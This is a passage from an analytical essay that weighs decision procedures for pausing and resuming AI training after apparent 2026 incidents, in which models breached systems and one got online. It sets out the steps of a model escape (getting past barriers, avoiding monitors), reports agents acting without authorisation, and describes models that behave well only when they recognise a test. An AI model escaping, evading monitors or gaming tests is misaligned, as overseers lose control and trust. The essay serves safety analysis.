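Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would therefore pause. Resuming is harder to justify, because after the repairs the run is worth more than stopping for good only if the remaining chance of catastrophe is below 10/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. An engineer who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would both pause the run, but only the colleague would resume it.

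OpenAI knows some of the costs fairly well. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. But the most important number, the chance of losing control, is the least reliable, because nobody has observed frequencies from which to estimate it.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If OpenAI considered only its own possible loss, say 1,000, it would resume at any chance below 1 in 100. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with outsiders during training if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. He sees unbounded damage differently, since no company could compensate people for a catastrophe.

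### Proportionate precaution

An official who follows Godard doesn't need to quantify the danger before ordering a pause. The July breach gave her more than enough evidence that the danger was credible. She would stop the most dangerous work and let the rest continue, much as OpenAI did in August when it held back its largest run but continued smaller ones. She would allow training to resume once engineers had repaired the known flaws, tested the repairs and shown that the remaining risk was acceptable.

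OpenAI's experience shows how this can fail. In August it said it was still introducing new controls that would prevent a single compromised program from reaching the internet by itself. About a month later, a configuration error let a model get online. People who respond to each incident with a proportionate repair may never be prepared for the next one.

OpenAI also decided for itself that its repairs were good enough. In the Pfizer case, by contrast, a public authority had assessed a company's drug, and a court then examined the authority's reasons. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. His request is closer to precaution than to an outright ban, because it sets a condition that OpenAI could meet.

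### Maximin

Under maximin, OpenAI would compare only the worst outcome of each choice. Stopping for good gives up a benefit of 10, while resuming might lose 100,000, so OpenAI should stop. It may resume only when someone can rule out the catastrophe altogether. No test could do that, so in practice the pause would be permanent.

The advice changes if a rival could cause the same catastrophe while OpenAI waits. The worst outcome is then a loss of 100,000 whatever OpenAI does, so maximin gives no reason to prefer stopping, even if stopping would halve the chance of catastrophe.

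### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum devised ongoing normative assessment for nanotechnology, so its application to OpenAI here is a reconstruction. But they also discuss some early ideas about artificial intelligence, tracing the ambitions of nanotechnology to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simple artificial neurons could compute any behaviour that someone can describe unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that people could describe all their abilities this way. He thought the simplest description of how we see that two shapes are alike might be the network that does it.

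He also conjectured that above some threshold of complexity, an object's structure is simpler than a description of what it can do. Its builder would then feel as helpless before it as people do before complex natural phenomena. Dupuy and Grinbaum expected engineers to seek out such complexity, and so lose control of their creations "by design" rather than by mistake.

This fits today's AI better than it fitted the nanotechnology of 2005. Engineers choose a model's structure and its rewards, but they often learn what it can do only by testing it. OpenAI similarly cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason to doubt that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation. Still, a monitor can be useful without a complete description of a model's behaviour, as long as it detects certain actions, such as connecting to a forbidden address.

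To apply the procedure, OpenAI would begin with an image of the disaster. For example, its staff might write a history of a weekend in 2028 when agents in a training run copied themselves to thousands of outside computers, and nobody could find all the copies. Governments, rival companies and the public would help revise the history and plan around it. After September, they would add a configuration error to the history.

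But two managers trying to prevent the disaster they had agreed on could draw opposite conclusions from the same history. One might want to stop training, while the other might want to train a stronger model quickly to guard the other models, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

The procedure also has no test for when training can resume. Dupuy and Grinbaum require only that the people involved agree they are following it correctly, and the catastrophe must always keep some weight. Both conditions could be met on 20 September as easily as on 1 October. OpenAI could add its own test, such as allowing training once outsiders had tried and failed to get past a barrier at every step in the history. This would be a good rule, but it comes from safety engineering, and an official who follows Godard could adopt it without any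 history of the future.

| Procedure | What OpenAI must know | Advice in September | When training may resume | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The chance of catastrophe and the value of each outcome | Pause and make repairs | When the remaining chance is below 1 in 10,000 | Nobody can measure that chance |
| Proportionate precaution | Whether the danger is credible, how bad it could be and what a pause costs | Pause the most dangerous runs | After repairs, tests and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | The company judges itself and may repair only the last flaw |
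| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Stop, unless a rival could cause the same disaster | When someone rules out the catastrophe | It ignores how likely the catastrophe is |
| Ongoing normative assessment | A credible and repulsive image of the disaster | Act against the disaster | No test | People can draw opposite policies from the same image |

### Where the method fits AI

Dupuy's complaint about forecasters applies well to AI. An investor who expects extremely capable AI by 2030 has a reason to pay for the data centres that would make it possible by then. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest stock market listing in history. The buyers presumably paid for what they expected its future models to do.

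Companies use forecasts to influence governments too. OpenAI has written of a "closing window" in which policymakers can establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. Governments may keep the window open longer if they respond with safeguards, or close it sooner if they conclude that they must help their own companies win. A forecaster who ignores these reactions will probably be wrong, though she can allow for them as the traffic office did, without projected time.

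Dupuy and Grinbaum are also right that people have to keep revising their norms. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models above a certain level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Mowshowitz would go further and count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Dupuy would probably approve, since he thinks people should take near misses as seriously as accidents.

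Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company, are another form of continuous assessment. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that their access falls short of the pledge.

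Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect a model planning to do so. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may report the refusal.

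An outsider can object when everyone inside agrees, which corrects a weakness in Dupuy and Grinbaum's procedure. But ordinary inspection also works this way. Bank supervisors have kept examiners inside large banks for decades without treating a financial collapse as inevitable.

Dupuy's claim about belief also has some support. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in interviews that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier. In the Florida filing, the state's attorney general complains, much as Dupuy does, that the company's leaders admit their product could threaten humanity's survival but say they cannot stop unless the government forces them to.

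There are other explanations. The models that worried the employees were not the ones OpenAI had just released, so selling one while fearing another may be consistent. Companies also gave up time and money because of the danger. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research continued. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if the safeguards weren't good enough by January. Anthropic therefore acted on a danger before it produced a disaster, which Dupuy thinks people can rarely do.

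### Announcing a race

A company that treats a dangerous future as fixed may help to bring it about. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to train a powerful model at once or wait for better safeguards. The figures show what each decision is worth to the company that makes it:

| The company's decision | If its rival waits | If its rival trains at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 2 |
| Train at once | 7 | 4 |

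Both companies wait if each expects the other to wait, and both train if each expects the other to train, which leaves them worse off than if both had waited. Either forecast comes true once the companies believe it, so there are two fixed points. A company should wait only if it thinks the chance of its rival waiting is above two thirds.

The effect of a warning depends on what it is about. If someone persuades both companies that nobody will slow down, both will train at once. But if they are persuaded that training at once is more dangerous than they thought, and each values it at 3 less, waiting becomes better whether the rival waits (8 against 4) or trains (2 against 1). A doomsayer should therefore describe the catastrophe vividly but avoid calling the race inevitable. This is hard under Dupuy's method, because a fixed future would include what both companies decide.

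The example is more hopeful than the one about ten countries, where each country gained by not cutting its emissions, whatever the others did. Losing control of a model would harm the company that trained it as well as everyone else, so a company that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to wait. It is less clear which example describes the real industry. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own most capable models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Companies may copy each other's restraint as readily as their haste, but proposing limits requires much less sacrifice than pausing.

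### How much a small failure tells us about a large one

Dupuy's singular events have no frequencies to count, but the incidents of 2026 provide frequencies for some of the steps towards a catastrophe. To escape permanently, a model would have to try to get out, get past the barriers, avoid the monitors, and then do something irreversible. Engineers now have evidence about the first three steps. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

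Suppose that models try to escape 1,000 times a year, that 1 attempt in 50 succeeds, and that the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. Two escapes a year would then go unnoticed. We would expect one catastrophe every 500 years if 1 in 1,000 of these led to irreversible harm, and one every 5 years if 1 in 10 did. Nobody has observed an unnoticed escape leading to such harm, and uncertainty about how often this would happen is enough to make the estimate vary a hundredfold.

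Engineers can still use the smaller failures to choose repairs. If they halve the number of escapes, they halve the danger, however likely the last step is, provided that the remaining escapes are no more dangerous than before. But they can't use the failures to work out whether the danger is small enough for training to resume.

A failure also shows how far to trust earlier repairs. Imagine that OpenAI's engineers were 80 per cent confident in the August repairs, and thought that good repairs had a 5 per cent chance of failing within a month and poor ones a 50 per cent chance. After the September escape, their confidence should have fallen to:

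(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Success is much less informative. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 for each run, the engineers would need about 30,000 independent runs without one. No company trains that many frontier models. OpenAI did some smaller runs in August, and a company can do thousands of them, but a small model may stay inside its restricted environment only because it isn't capable enough to get out.

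A low number of recorded incidents can also be misleading. If agents had used the weakness that METR and Redwood found, OpenAI might have recorded fewer incidents even as more occurred. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model that does may behave well only during the test. OpenAI also wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that grade the model, so that it doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning.

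Other industries have made mistakes of this kind. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An inquiry led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. But injuries such as falls on stairs have different causes from refinery explosions. The breach of Hugging Face is more like a small fuel leak, because the models used some of the abilities that a model would need to escape permanently, and got past some of the same kinds of barriers. An AI catastrophe is therefore less singular than Dupuy supposes, although his doubts about the last step remain reasonable.

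OpenAI's tests before it resumed training mostly concerned the earlier steps. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more capable model might still find a harder one. In the example with the training run, waiting another three weeks for outsiders to check the repairs would have meant a loss of about 0.2. The delay would have been worthwhile if their check reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 in a million.
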